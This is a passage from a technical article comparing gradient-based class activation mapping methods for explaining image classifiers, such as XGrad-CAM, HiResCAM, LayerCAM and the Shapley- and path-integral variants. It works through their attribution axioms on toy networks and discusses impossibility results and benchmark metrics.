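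XGrad-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 2.2 percentage points, and Fu and colleagues observe that its heatmaps cover more of the object. But Grad-CAM++ has the largest drop, although it breaks both axioms by far the most. If the test is a good measure of heatmap quality, then how closely a method satisfies the axioms is a poor guide to that quality. Among the other three methods, the drop rises as the conservation error falls, but it doesn't follow the sensitivity error, since Ablation-CAM has no sensitivity error and a smaller drop than XGrad-CAM.

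The design may favour Grad-CAM++, which was meant to produce broad heatmaps. Two heatmaps can select the same pixels but hide different amounts of the image. One with values around 0.9 throughout its top fifth hides nearly everything there, while one that falls off quickly to 0.4 leaves much of it visible. Broad, flat heatmaps therefore have an advantage.

Desai and Ramaswamy ran the opposite test on ImageNet images, keeping the highlighted pixels and discarding the rest. Each method could keep the same number of pixels. The table gives the average drop in confidence in per cent. A smaller drop is better here because it means the kept pixels were enough for the network.

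| | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, top 30% of pixels | 38.9 | 43.4 | 60.0 |
| VGG-16, top 50% of pixels | 34.5 | 40.3 | 53.3 |
| AlexNet, top 30% of pixels | 77.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| AlexNet, top 50% of pixels | 76.6 | 80.4 | 79.4 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ ranks first in one test and a distant last in the other. Desai and Ramaswamy say their results differ from the original Grad-CAM++ results because the earlier comparison didn't hold the number of pixels equal. This can't be the full explanation, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared regions of equal area and found Grad-CAM++ at least as good as Grad-CAM.

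Ablation-CAM does better in all four rows, which gives some support for using removal drops. However, these results use the original denominator, with which the method doesn't satisfy removal sensitivity. The AlexNet rows also raise doubts about the test, because showing the network half of the image instead of 30% made almost no difference. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet's weaker generalisation. The blanked-out background could be confusing the network so much that it hardly matters which pixels remain.

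**Class discrimination.** Most ImageNet photographs contain only one kind of object, so the confidence test can't detect when a heatmap highlights the wrong one. Fu and colleagues checked for this with the test mentioned earlier for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which used five people and 100 two-class photographs. They retrained the network on Pascal VOC 2007, and participants could also answer "none" or "both", which counted as wrong. Fu and colleagues considered the guided heatmaps just as class-specific as the plain ones, and easier to judge because they show more detail.

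People answered correctly about 70% of the time whether they saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM or XGrad-CAM. If each person judged all 200 heatmaps, there were 1,000 answers per method, and the best and worst of the three differ by about nine answers, which is well within chance. So a large reduction in both errors made no measurable difference to whether people could tell the classes apart.

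Fu and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM++ may have got only 31% right because it violates the axioms. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, which still seems a better explanation, since a common factor in the weights, however large, would not have changed what the five people saw.

The tests give a decent practical reason to prefer XGrad-CAM to Grad-CAM on VGG-16, since it takes the same time and did slightly better on one test and no worse on the other. But they are weak evidence for the axioms. The only measured benefit is a 2.2-point improvement in confidence drop on one network, and the method that violates the axioms most scored best on that test.

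### Where the reweighting changes nothing

XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at the last spatial layer of a network with global average pooling, so Fu and colleagues ran all their comparisons on VGG-16. Switching from Grad-CAM to XGrad-CAM at that layer of a ResNet therefore leaves the map unchanged.

Desai and Ramaswamy wrongly say that Grad-CAM++ is also equivalent to Grad-CAM on such networks, and they left it out of their ResNet and Inception experiments for this reason. In the small pooling network, Grad-CAM's weights are 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 2, whereas the Grad-CAM++ formula gives about 0.22 and 0.4, a ratio of 1 to 1.8. If the second classifier weight is negative, Grad-CAM++ gives F2 zero weight and the difference is much larger. Fu and colleagues do not include Grad-CAM++ in their proof.

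In earlier layers of a ResNet, the gradients vary from position to position, so XGrad-CAM gives a different heatmap from Grad-CAM. But more biases and ReLUs lie above the target layer, including the hidden biases from batch normalisation that Srinivas and Fleuret found to be large. The method is most useful where the rest of the network is non-linear enough for the reweighting to matter but shallow enough for the leftover terms to stay small. The last spatial layer of VGG-16 fits this description well because it is followed by a short stack of fully connected layers, which few newer image classifiers have.

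The derivation of XGrad-CAM uses two axioms, sensitivity and conservation, but the method is also credited with axioms it doesn't satisfy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, a survey by Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), lists its axioms as "sensitivity, implementation invariance, and graduality". Fu and colleagues write that gradient-based CAM methods violate implementation invariance, because the heatmap depends on the choice of layer. They don't discuss graduality, and the closest axiom they do discuss is continuity, which requires similar explanations for nearly identical inputs. They say these methods generally violate that too, because gradients in deep networks are so erratic.

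The weight formula in the survey is correct, but Dagnaw and colleagues also warn that selecting or tuning the axioms often requires domain expertise. XGrad-CAM has nothing to tune, because the formula fixes every weight once the user has chosen the network, the layer and the class.

### How software computes the weights

In code, XGrad-CAM differs from Grad-CAM by a line or two. The script released by Fu and colleagues, *XGrad-CAM.py*, runs the network forward and backward once and stores the target layer's activations and gradients. To compute each feature map's weight, it multiplies the activations and gradients position by position, sums the products, and divides by the sum of the activations plus 0.000001. For F1, the weight is (4 × 2 − 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4. The script also computes Grad-CAM for comparison, using the mean of the stored gradients as the weight.

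Other implementations use the same formula. In the pytorch-grad-cam library, *xgrad_cam.py* divides each product by the sum of the activations and then adds up the results. The TorchCAM library, whose code and formula appear in Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*, adds up the products before dividing, which gives the same result. Both libraries add a small constant to the denominator, 0.0000001 in pytorch-grad-cam and 0.00000001 in TorchCAM. This avoids dividing zero by zero when a feature map is inactive everywhere, and gives such a map a weight of zero.

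*XGrad-CAM.py* targets layer 30 of VGG-16 in PyTorch's numbering, which is the max-pooling layer after the last convolution. Its grid is 7 by 7, compared with 14 by 14 for the convolutional layer. After computing the map, the script applies a ReLU, enlarges the map to 224 by 224 pixels, subtracts the minimum and divides by the maximum. These steps lose the totals that the weights were designed to get right, so a user who wants to check either axiom has to take the map before the ReLU. Without the enlargement, the subtraction and division would turn the example network's maps from all three methods into (0, 1), although this is unavoidable with only two positions.

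The formula also assumes non-negative activations, such as those produced by a ReLU. Fu and colleagues mention this assumption when they choose the denominator for Ablation-CAM, which XGrad-CAM shares. Many newer networks use activation functions that can output negative numbers, so the sum of a feature map's activations can be close to zero. For example, with activations (4, −3.9) and gradients (2, 1), the products add up to 4.1 and the activations to 0.1, so the weight is 41 and the weighted map is (164, −159.9). The map still adds up to 4.1, as the derivation intended, but the final ReLU keeps the 164 and removes the −159.9, so this one feature map could dominate the heatmap.

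## CAM variants built on element-wise products, path integrals and Shapley values

XGrad-CAM corrects how many points each feature map gets, but it still spreads them over the grid in proportion to the activations. HiResCAM drops the single weight per map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply gradient and activation at each position and only then add up the feature maps:

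M(x, y) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y) × Fₖ(x, y).

In the example network this gives 2 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 8 on the left and −1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5 on the right. XGrad-CAM gives 5.6 and 7.4, so the two methods rank the sides in opposite orders of importance.

We can settle the question by removing positions instead of feature maps. The drops calculated earlier were 8 for the left position and 5 for the right, the same as HiResCAM's values. The last column below shows the sensitivity error calculated for positions.

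| | Left | Right | Sum | Error for positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the position is removed | 8 | 5 | 13 | – |
| HiResCAM | 8 | 5 | 13 | 0% |
| Ablation-CAM | 5.6 | 6.4 | 12 | 29% |
| XGrad-CAM | 5.6 | 7.4 | 13 | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 58% |

XGrad-CAM ranks the positions wrongly, although its errors for feature maps and for the total were only 8.3% and 7.1%.

### Conservation does not fix location

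HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM both sum to 13 because they add up the same products of gradient and activation. XGrad-CAM sets its weights so that map k contributes Gₖ, the sum of these products over the map, and the whole heatmap sums to ΣGₖ. HiResCAM adds the products first across feature maps and then across positions. The two totals are therefore equal on every network and image, and both fall short of the score by the bias term.

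The contributions of the individual feature maps also agree, since map k adds Gₖ to the total of either heatmap. HiResCAM therefore has the same sensitivity and conservation errors as XGrad-CAM, as Fu and colleagues define them. Their axioms constrain the total for each feature map and the total for the whole heatmap. These totals don't depend on where the points lie, so randomly shuffling the positions in a finished heatmap would change neither error.

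The network's output does not depend on F2(left), so raising this activation from 0 to 3 leaves the score, all the gradients and the HiResCAM map unchanged. But XGrad-CAM's weight for F2 falls from 2 to 1, and its map changes from (5.6, 7.4) to (8.6, 4.4), which switches the brighter side.

### HiResCAM's guarantee

Suppose that a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, with nothing in between. The class score is then

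S = Σ vₖ(x, y) Fₖ(x, y) + b,

with a separate weight for every position of every feature map. The gradients are these weights, so each cell of the HiResCAM map is the part of the score that comes from that position. The cells add up to S − b, and removing a position lowers the score by exactly the value of its cell. Draelos and Carin conclude that HiResCAM highlights all the locations that raise the class score and no others.

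The guarantee applies only at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single fully connected layer, so it doesn't cover networks such as VGG-16 that have several. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do end in one, but they put global average pooling before it, and in that case HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original CAM give the same heatmap. To test the difference, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. The guarantee also concerns positions in the feature maps, each of which depends on a large patch of the image.

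HiResCAM's perfect result on the example network was not guaranteed, because the network has a hidden layer. With the bias of −1 in h2 considered earlier, HiResCAM still gives 8 and 5, but removing the right side now lowers the score by only 4. For the saturated score 10 − ReLU(10 − F(left) − F(right)) at activations (8, 6), all the gradients are zero, so the HiResCAM map is blank.

Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network used. For Grad-CAM, the average ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM, it was always 0 by construction, because on these networks the HiResCAM map is the ground truth. Grad-CAM outlined objects better. Its overlap with the true outlines (intersection over union) was 31.8% on the ResNet variant, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Crowd workers compared the heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs,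 and for most classes they judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object.

Draelos and Carin agree with Sundararajan and colleagues that overlap with the object does not test an explanation. They are right, but this means the case for HiResCAM rests on the proof rather than the experiments. Draelos and Carin also show two lung abnormalities in chest scans for which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

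LayerCAM (2021) differs from HiResCAM only in replacing negative gradients with zero before multiplying. In the example network this removes the −1 at F1(right), so the map becomes (8, 6). The map sums to the class score, 14, but only because removing the −1 raises the total by 1, which happens to equal the bias. Cai counts LayerCAM among the methods that rest on a confusion between locating an object and explaining a prediction.

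A wildlife study shows why people still use LayerCAM. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find harbour seals in aerial photographs and compared LayerCAM with HiResCAM on 76 test images. The brightest pixel fell inside the seal's box in 125 of 132 cases with LayerCAM and 92 with HiResCAM. That may be welcome when checking that a detector responds to seals and not to rocks. But a detector has many layers after its convolutional features, so HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply, and the hit rates don't show which map better describes the network.

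### Path integrals

HiResCAM removes the spatial averaging and leaves saturation untouched. Integrated Grad-CAM does roughly the opposite. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, set out to reduce Grad-CAM's violations of Sensitivity(a), which they blame on inactive ReLUs. They brighten the image in steps from black to full brightness and compute

M = ∫₀¹ ReLU( Σₖ gₖ(α) × [Fₖ(α) − Fₖ(0)] ) dα,

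where Fₖ(α) is the feature map at brightness α and gₖ(α) is the sum of its gradients over all positions. Apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the baseline activations, this is the average of the Grad-CAM maps for the dimmed copies.

The repair works for the saturated network. If the feature maps grow in proportion to the brightness, the gradients are 1 until the activations add up to 10, at α = 5/7, and 0 afterwards. The map is then about (4.1, 3.1) instead of blank, but its total is 7.1 and the score is 10. They differ because the formula multiplies each gradient by the whole change in activation so far, whereas integrated gradients multiplies it by the small change at that step, as completeness requires.

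Integrated Grad-CAM also still averages the gradients over spatial positions. In the example network, the gradients are constant along the path, so it gives the same map as Grad-CAM, (2, 3.5). For the score ReLU(F(left) − F(right)) at (4, 1), the gradients 1 and −1 cancel in the average at every step, so the heatmap is still blank, which violates Sensitivity(a).

The ReLU inside the integral causes another error. If a position contributes 3 on the first half of the path and −3 on the second, its average contribution is 0, but applying the ReLU at each step raises it to 1.5.

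With 20 steps, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. Sattarzadeh and colleagues kept the top 15% of pixels and measured how much confidence the network lost. Integrated Grad-CAM reduced the average loss from 49.5% to 48.0% on VGG-16 and from 35.8% to 34.5% on ResNet-50. Better gradients are unlikely to explain the ResNet-50 result. If the target layer feeds straight into the pooling, the gradients of the class score are the same at every brightness, so Integrated Grad-CAM adds only the activations of the dimmer copies.

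*RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) uses the small changes in activation instead. For each unit, it sums gradient times change in activation along the path, then averages these sums over a feature map's positions to get the map's weight. The sums for all units add up to the change in the score, by the same argument that proves completeness for integrated gradients. But the method then multiplies each weight by its feature map, so the activations enter a second time and the heatmap no longer sums to that change. In the example network, the weights are 3.5 and 3, and the heatmap sums to 26.5.

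The method does better on Sensitivity(a), at least before the final ReLU. If only one feature map differs from the baseline, its weight is the change in the score divided by the number of positions, so it is nonzero whenever the score changes. But if the feature map lowers the score, the final ReLU blanks it. Lucas and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies any axioms and rely on tests with VGG-19. When the network was 100% confident, some of Grad-CAM's heatmaps were too faint to see, while theirs were visible. They note that explaining the score before the softmax reduces saturation at the output, though earlier layers can still saturate.

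Hamilton and colleagues integrate over positions of the feature maps and not over the image. Each position gets a dial between 0 and 1 that multiplies all the activations there. The method turns all the dials up together and credits each position with the change that its own dial causes:

a(x, y) = Σₖ Fₖ(x, y) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y), taken at αF, dα.

This is integrated gradients applied to the feature maps and summed across channels. It does no spatial averaging, so Sensitivity(a), Sensitivity(b) and completeness also hold for positions. HiResCAM is the same method with the integral approximated by a single step at full activation.

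| | Example network | Sum | Saturated network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (2, 3.5) | 5.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | (2, 3.5) | 5.5 | (4.1, 3.1) | 7.1 |
| RSI-Grad-CAM | (14, 12.5) | 26.5 | (40, 30) | 70 |
| Integrated gradients over positions | (8, 5) | 13 | (5.7, 4.3) | 10 |
| Required by completeness | | 13 | | 10 |

With the bias of −1 in h2, HiResCAM gave 5 on the right, but the integral gives 4, which equals the drop. The integral also takes less computation than Integrated Grad-CAM for the same number of steps, because the convolutional layers below the target layer run only once.

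Applying a final ReLU to the map would still break completeness. For ReLU(F(left) − F(right)), the map (4, −1) sums to 3, the correct total, but its rectified version sums to 4. The axioms also hold only for the part of the network above the chosen layer. Lucas and colleagues point out that integrated gradients on a hidden layer loses implementation invariance for the whole network, and that nobody knows which activations should represent a feature's absence.

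Hamilton and colleagues use this freedom to choose the baseline in image search, with a related method for networks with pooling. In one example, they examined why a picture of a guitar player matched another one. Without a background image as the baseline, the heatmap focused on the guitar. When they used the second-best match, a picture of a guitar, as the baseline, the heatmap moved to the player because the guitar no longer distinguished the two results.

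*IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) also has "integrated" in its full name, but it integrates the scores used in Score-CAM, a method that doesn't use gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that leaves only the map's active regions visible, and weights the map by the network's score for the masked image. IS-CAM applies each mask at N different strengths and averages the N scores.

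The IS-CAM paper calls the method axiomatic and states Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, but it proves neither for IS-CAM. The proof for integrated gradients doesn't apply, because it concerns the integral of a slope, while IS-CAM averages the output itself. For f(x) = x between 0 and 1, the average slope is 1, which equals the full change in the output, but the average output is 1/2. IS-CAM can violate Sensitivity(b) for feature maps. If a map is active on the object but the later layers ignore it, its mask still reveals the object, so the map gets a large weight.

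Naidu and colleagues used 15 strengths for each of VGG-16's 512 feature maps, which requires 7,680 forward passes per image. Their method's average drop in confidence was 63.3% on VGG-16, compared with 66.0% for Score-CAM. On a ResNet, their method did slightly worse than Score-CAM, with a drop of 64.9% compared with 64.2%.

### Feature maps or positions as players

Calculating Shapley values requires first choosing the players. With the two feature maps as players, the example network's values were 7.5 for F1 and 5.5 for F2. With the two positions as players, they are 8 for the left and 5 for the right, since the effect of removing one position doesn't depend on whether the other is present. Both pairs add up to 13, but the first splits that total only by filter and the second only by location.

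Three methods with similar names make different choices:

| | Players | An absent player becomes | What the players divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | Feature maps | Zero | Class score |
| Shap-CAM | Positions | The feature map's average | Class probability |
| ShapleyCAM | Positions | Zero | Class score plus log-probability |

Jung and Oh (2021) introduced LIFT-CAM in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. They would like to weight each feature map by its Shapley value, but computing that exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate it with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which needs one backward pass. In the example network, the rule gives 7 and 6, while the exact Shapley values are 7.5 and 5.5. With the bias of −1 in h2, it gives the exact Shapley values, 7.5 and 4.5, while XGrad-CAM still assigns 7 and 6. The approximation is also exact whenever the rest of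 the network is linear.

Jung and Oh claim local accuracy, SHAP's name for completeness. Their weights do add up to the change in the score, but the heatmap doesn't. A Shapley value is already a feature map's total contribution, and LIFT-CAM then multiplies it by the map's activations. F1's activations add up to 5 and F2's to 3, so the two maps receive 7 × 5 = 35 and 6 × 3 = 18 points, 53 in all. Rescaling can't correct this because the extra factor differs between the maps.

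In the small pooling network, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 3, and LIFT-CAM gives the map (10, 11.5). The exact breakdown of the score by position is (2, 3.5). The original CAM's map, (4, 7), has the same proportions, but LIFT-CAM's doesn't, so even exact Shapley values lead to the wrong heatmap here. In networks like this one, the Shapley values equal the drops in score from removing each map, so LIFT-CAM produces the same heatmap as the original Ablation-CAM, which Jung and Oh criticise as less reliable. Dividing each weight by the map's total activation would solve the problem, as it did when Fu and colleagues restated Ablation-CAM.

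To test whether Shapley values make good weights, Jung and Oh also estimated them by sampling random orders of the feature maps. On VGG-16 and the Pascal VOC photographs, going from 1 order to 100 reduced the average drop in confidence from 22.9% to 16.7%. On ImageNet the same change made little difference, from 28.2% to 27.5%. A hundred orders of 512 feature maps take about 51,000 forward passes through the later layers, while LIFT-CAM uses a single backward pass.

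*Shap-CAM* uses the Shapley value of each position directly as the heatmap, without a second multiplication. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate these values from m random orders of the n positions, which takes about m × n forward passes, or 4,900 for a 7 by 7 grid and 100 orders. They report better recognition and localisation than earlier methods, and they improved a small "student" network by training it with a loss based on the heatmaps.

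Their baseline replaces the value at an absent position with the average of the feature map. If each map uses its own average, replacing every position leaves the pooled values unchanged in a network with global average pooling, so the network gives the same output with all positions absent as with all present. To satisfy completeness, the attributions must then sum to zero, however confident the network is.

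The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of positions. With a baseline of zero, the left position in the example network got 8 and the right got 5. If we use the averages as the baseline instead (2.5 for F1 and 1.5 for F2), the left gets 3 and the right gets 3.5. Both results are valid, because the left raises the score more relative to zero activation, while the right raises it slightly more relative to the average.

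### ShapleyCAM and the second-order term

Cai avoids sampling by replacing the network's output with a simpler function whose Shapley values have a formula. The players are positions, and an absent position has zero activation in every feature map. If the simpler function is linear, with slopes equal to the gradients at the current activations, a position's credit is its gradient times its activation, regardless of the order of removal. HiResCAM therefore computes the Shapley values of the linearised network.

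ShapleyCAM adds the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which describe how the gradients change. Let X be the list of all activations, Xⱼ the same list with everything except position j set to zero, and H the matrix of second derivatives. The derivation goes as follows:

1. When position j joins a set T of positions already present, the second-order part of the output changes by ½XⱼᵀHXⱼ − XᵀHXⱼ + X_TᵀHXⱼ, where X_T contains the activations of that set.
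2. Across all orders, each other position comes before j exactly half the time. On average, X_T is therefore ½(X − Xⱼ).
3. Substituting this average cancels the terms with Xⱼ on both sides and leaves −½XᵀHXⱼ.

For x² at x = 3, gradient times activation gives 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is −½ × 3 × 2 × 3 = −9, which brings the attribution to 9, equal to the output. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the correction reduces each attribution from 1 to 1/2. The corrected attributions in both examples are the exact Shapley values.

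Only a variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps these corrected values unaltered, and only until it applies the ReLU. ShapleyCAM itself averages the corrected gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, so the cells of its map are generally not the Shapley values of the positions.

The part of a convolutional classifier above the target layer is usually piecewise linear, made of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling. On each piece, the gradients are constant and the second derivatives of the class score are zero. The new term is therefore zero for the class score, so ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM-H to HiResCAM. In the saturated network, the gradients are also zero, so the heatmap is blank, although the true Shapley values of the two positions are 6 and 4. The heatmap misses these values because a Taylor expansion at one point can't account for a kink elsewhere.

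The term survives in practice because Cai explains a different quantity, the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. The logarithm of the softmax is curved, and it supplies all the second derivatives in such a network. Working through the algebra, the correction at position j is

½ Σₖ pₖ (zₖ − z̄) eₖⱼ,

where k runs over all the classes, pₖ is the probability of class k, eₖⱼ is the HiResCAM value for class k at position j, zₖ is the sum of those values over positions, and z̄ is the average of the zₖ weighted by the probabilities. The target class doesn't appear in this expression. The correction is the same whichever class one wants to explain, so it can't help to tell one class from another.

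The correction is also small when the network gives the class a high probability. If the example network has a second class with a score of 12 and the same bias of 1, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Its first-order map for Cai's quantity then sums to about 13.2, and the correction adds about 0.2. If the scores stay within a fixed range, the correction goes to zero as the probability approaches 1.

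The extra computation is modest because software can multiply H by X with one more backward pass, without storing H. On ResNet-50, Cai needed 40 minutes for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. The combined quality score in Cai's benchmark rose from 78.64 for Grad-CAM to 78.77, about as small a gain as one would expect from the formula.

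### GRALIS

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines the Shapley value with integrated gradients. It uses the Shapley value's sum over sets of features already present when feature i is added. For each set, the Shapley value credits feature i with the resulting change in output. GRALIS instead raises feature i and the features in the set together from the baseline to their full values, and credits feature i with its integrated gradient along this joint path. An optional weight, called a locality kernel, favours some sets over others.

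The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, but their combination doesn't. On a joint path, part of the change in output is due to the other features in the set, and the calculation for feature i leaves that part out. Fanale shows that the resulting error has a closed form when all sets get their ordinary Shapley weights. An interaction among d features, the part of the output that appears only when all d are present, contributes only 1/d of its true size to the total.

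For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 1/4, so the attributions sum to 1/2, while the output is 1. In a product of d features, a feature receives credit only if it joins last, which happens in 1/d of the orders. Integrating α^(d−1) along the joint path contributes another factor of 1/d. Each feature therefore gets 1/d² of the interaction, and all d features together get 1/d.

Fanale proves the formula for multilinear functions, in which the output depends linearly on each feature while the others stay fixed. The total doesn't require this condition, because integrated gradients is complete on every joint path, so the formula also applies to the example network. With the two feature maps as features, F1 alone adds 8 to the baseline score, F2 alone adds 6 and both together add 13, so their interaction is −1. GRALIS gives F1 7.5, the average of 8 and 7, and F2 6, the average of 6 and 6. The total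 of 13.5 is too high by 0.5, half the size of the interaction.

So the error can be positive or negative, and it can be large. In Fanale's small example, the attributions add up to 8.5, where completeness requires 11. The formula is useful for an audit because it separates this structural error from sampling noise, which shrinks as more orders are sampled. But it's odd to present the formula as an advantage over the ordinary Shapley value, which has no such error.

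The locality kernel worsens the problem by giving the largest weight to sets near the baseline rather than the input. Fanale shows that the kernel can also assign different attributions to two features with interchangeable roles.

The theory behind GRALIS covers Grad-CAM only without its final ReLU, because the theory requires attributions to be linear in the model. Suppose two models give a position attributions of 2 and −2. After a ReLU these become 2 and 0, which sum to 2, but the sum of the two models gives that position 0. The same objection applies to every CAM variant that ends with a ReLU.

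GRALIS needs m × n × k gradient evaluations for m sampled orders, n features and k steps per path. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 positions, so 100 orders and 20 steps require 98,000 evaluations, which software can process in batches. Fanale tested the method on 1,187 images of breast tissue and describes the validation as preliminary.

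## Whether meeting the axioms gives better explanations

People use attributions to answer questions about a model, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant or whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for sufficiently rich models, complete and linear attributions can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

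### What a complete attribution tells the user

The questions concern how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed. A user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the user's rule for choosing by its worst cases. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that fit the first description. Its sensitivity (a statistical term, unrelated to the axioms) is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that fit the second.

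Someone who ignores the attribution and says "falls" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Completeness has its usual meaning, with the baseline output averaged if there are several baseline inputs. The linearity condition is weak because it requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

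The theorem also requires some baseline inputs to lie outside the interval the user asks about. The possible models must include ones that behave in any given way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, which ReLU networks can do.

The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose the input is 3, the baseline is 0 and δ = 1, so the range of interest is 2 to 4. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(3) − f(0).

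| Model | f(0) | f(3) | Attribution | Output between 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| B: x − 2·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| C: ReLU(x − 2) + 3·ReLU(1 − x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | Rises |

If a user who sees an attribution of 1 says "rises" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for model A and 1 − q for model B. Model C is identical to A between 2 and 4, but its attribution is −2 because it differs from A near the baseline.

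Adding features doesn't help, because the general proof can use models that ignore all features but one. Completeness and linearity then require that feature's attribution to equal the whole change in the model's output from the baseline, so the problem is the same as with one feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. This conclusion can be wrong even about the effect of adding or dropping a criterion. If a criterion raises the outcome by 1 when used alone and lowers it by 1 when added to a second criterion, its Shapley value is 0.

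The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule could still work for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider the models axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models, provided that the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. The result needs a further condition, such as a baseline with mean zero. With n = 2, the signs differ for about 31% of the models when the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only about 1% when the baseline is the single value 0.9.

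### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the theorem allows, using five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. The two tasks were to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

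The researchers plotted true positives against false positives at 40 decision thresholds. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

The tabular results are more informative than the image results. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers tested ten pixels per image. Changing one pixel slightly reveals little about the regions people look at in a heatmap. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, also failed in the image experiments, so completeness can't be the only cause of the failures.

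### Questions outside the theorem

The theorem leaves several questions open to attribution methods:

- For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the effect of each feature.
- For a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on it can have a specificity and sensitivity of 1 on a task where complete and linear methods can fail.
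- For a feature's removal, a method that satisfies removal sensitivity gives the drop in the score by definition.
- Some classes of network are not rich enough for the theorem. In a network without biases, the output along the line from zero is proportional to the input, so models A and B can't both occur. Gradient times input is complete there, and dividing it by a nonzero input recovers the gradient.

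XGrad-CAM leaves out the bias term, so it is generally not complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But its heatmap can mislead a user in the same way. In the example network, F1(right) gets a positive attribution although raising it lowers the score.

The theorem limits the information that a user can extract from SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy both of its axioms. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. That description better fits the conflict between removal sensitivity and conservation.

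Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. For some questions this always works, but it can take many model evaluations. In one example, they test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Doing this with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

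The axioms don't guarantee stability either. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients can vary substantially after small changes to the input or minor updates to the model. Its reliability index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the attributions. A method that returned the same attributions for every input and model would get a perfect score of 1, so the index is useful only alongside a test of whether the attributions are right.

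### Cai's benchmark

Cai compared gradient-based CAM methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 12 networks and explaining the class that each network predicted. The output was the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. The software multiplies the image by the heatmap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that pixels with low values go dark. Six metrics describe the result:

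- Average drop is the relative fall in the class probability on the masked image. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%, and a rise counts as zero. Lower is better.
- Increase in confidence is the share of images for which the probability rises. Higher is better.
- Average drop in deletion is the fall when the image is multiplied by 1 minus the heatmap, which darkens the highlighted parts. Higher is better.
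- Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new one computed from the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Higher is better.
- Complexity is the average value of the heatmap. Lower is better.
- ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 100 minus complexity and 100 minus average drop. Higher is better.

VGG-16 is the important case because XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM coincide at the layer before global average pooling in the other convolutional networks. The table gives the results, in per cent, for VGG-16's late target layer.

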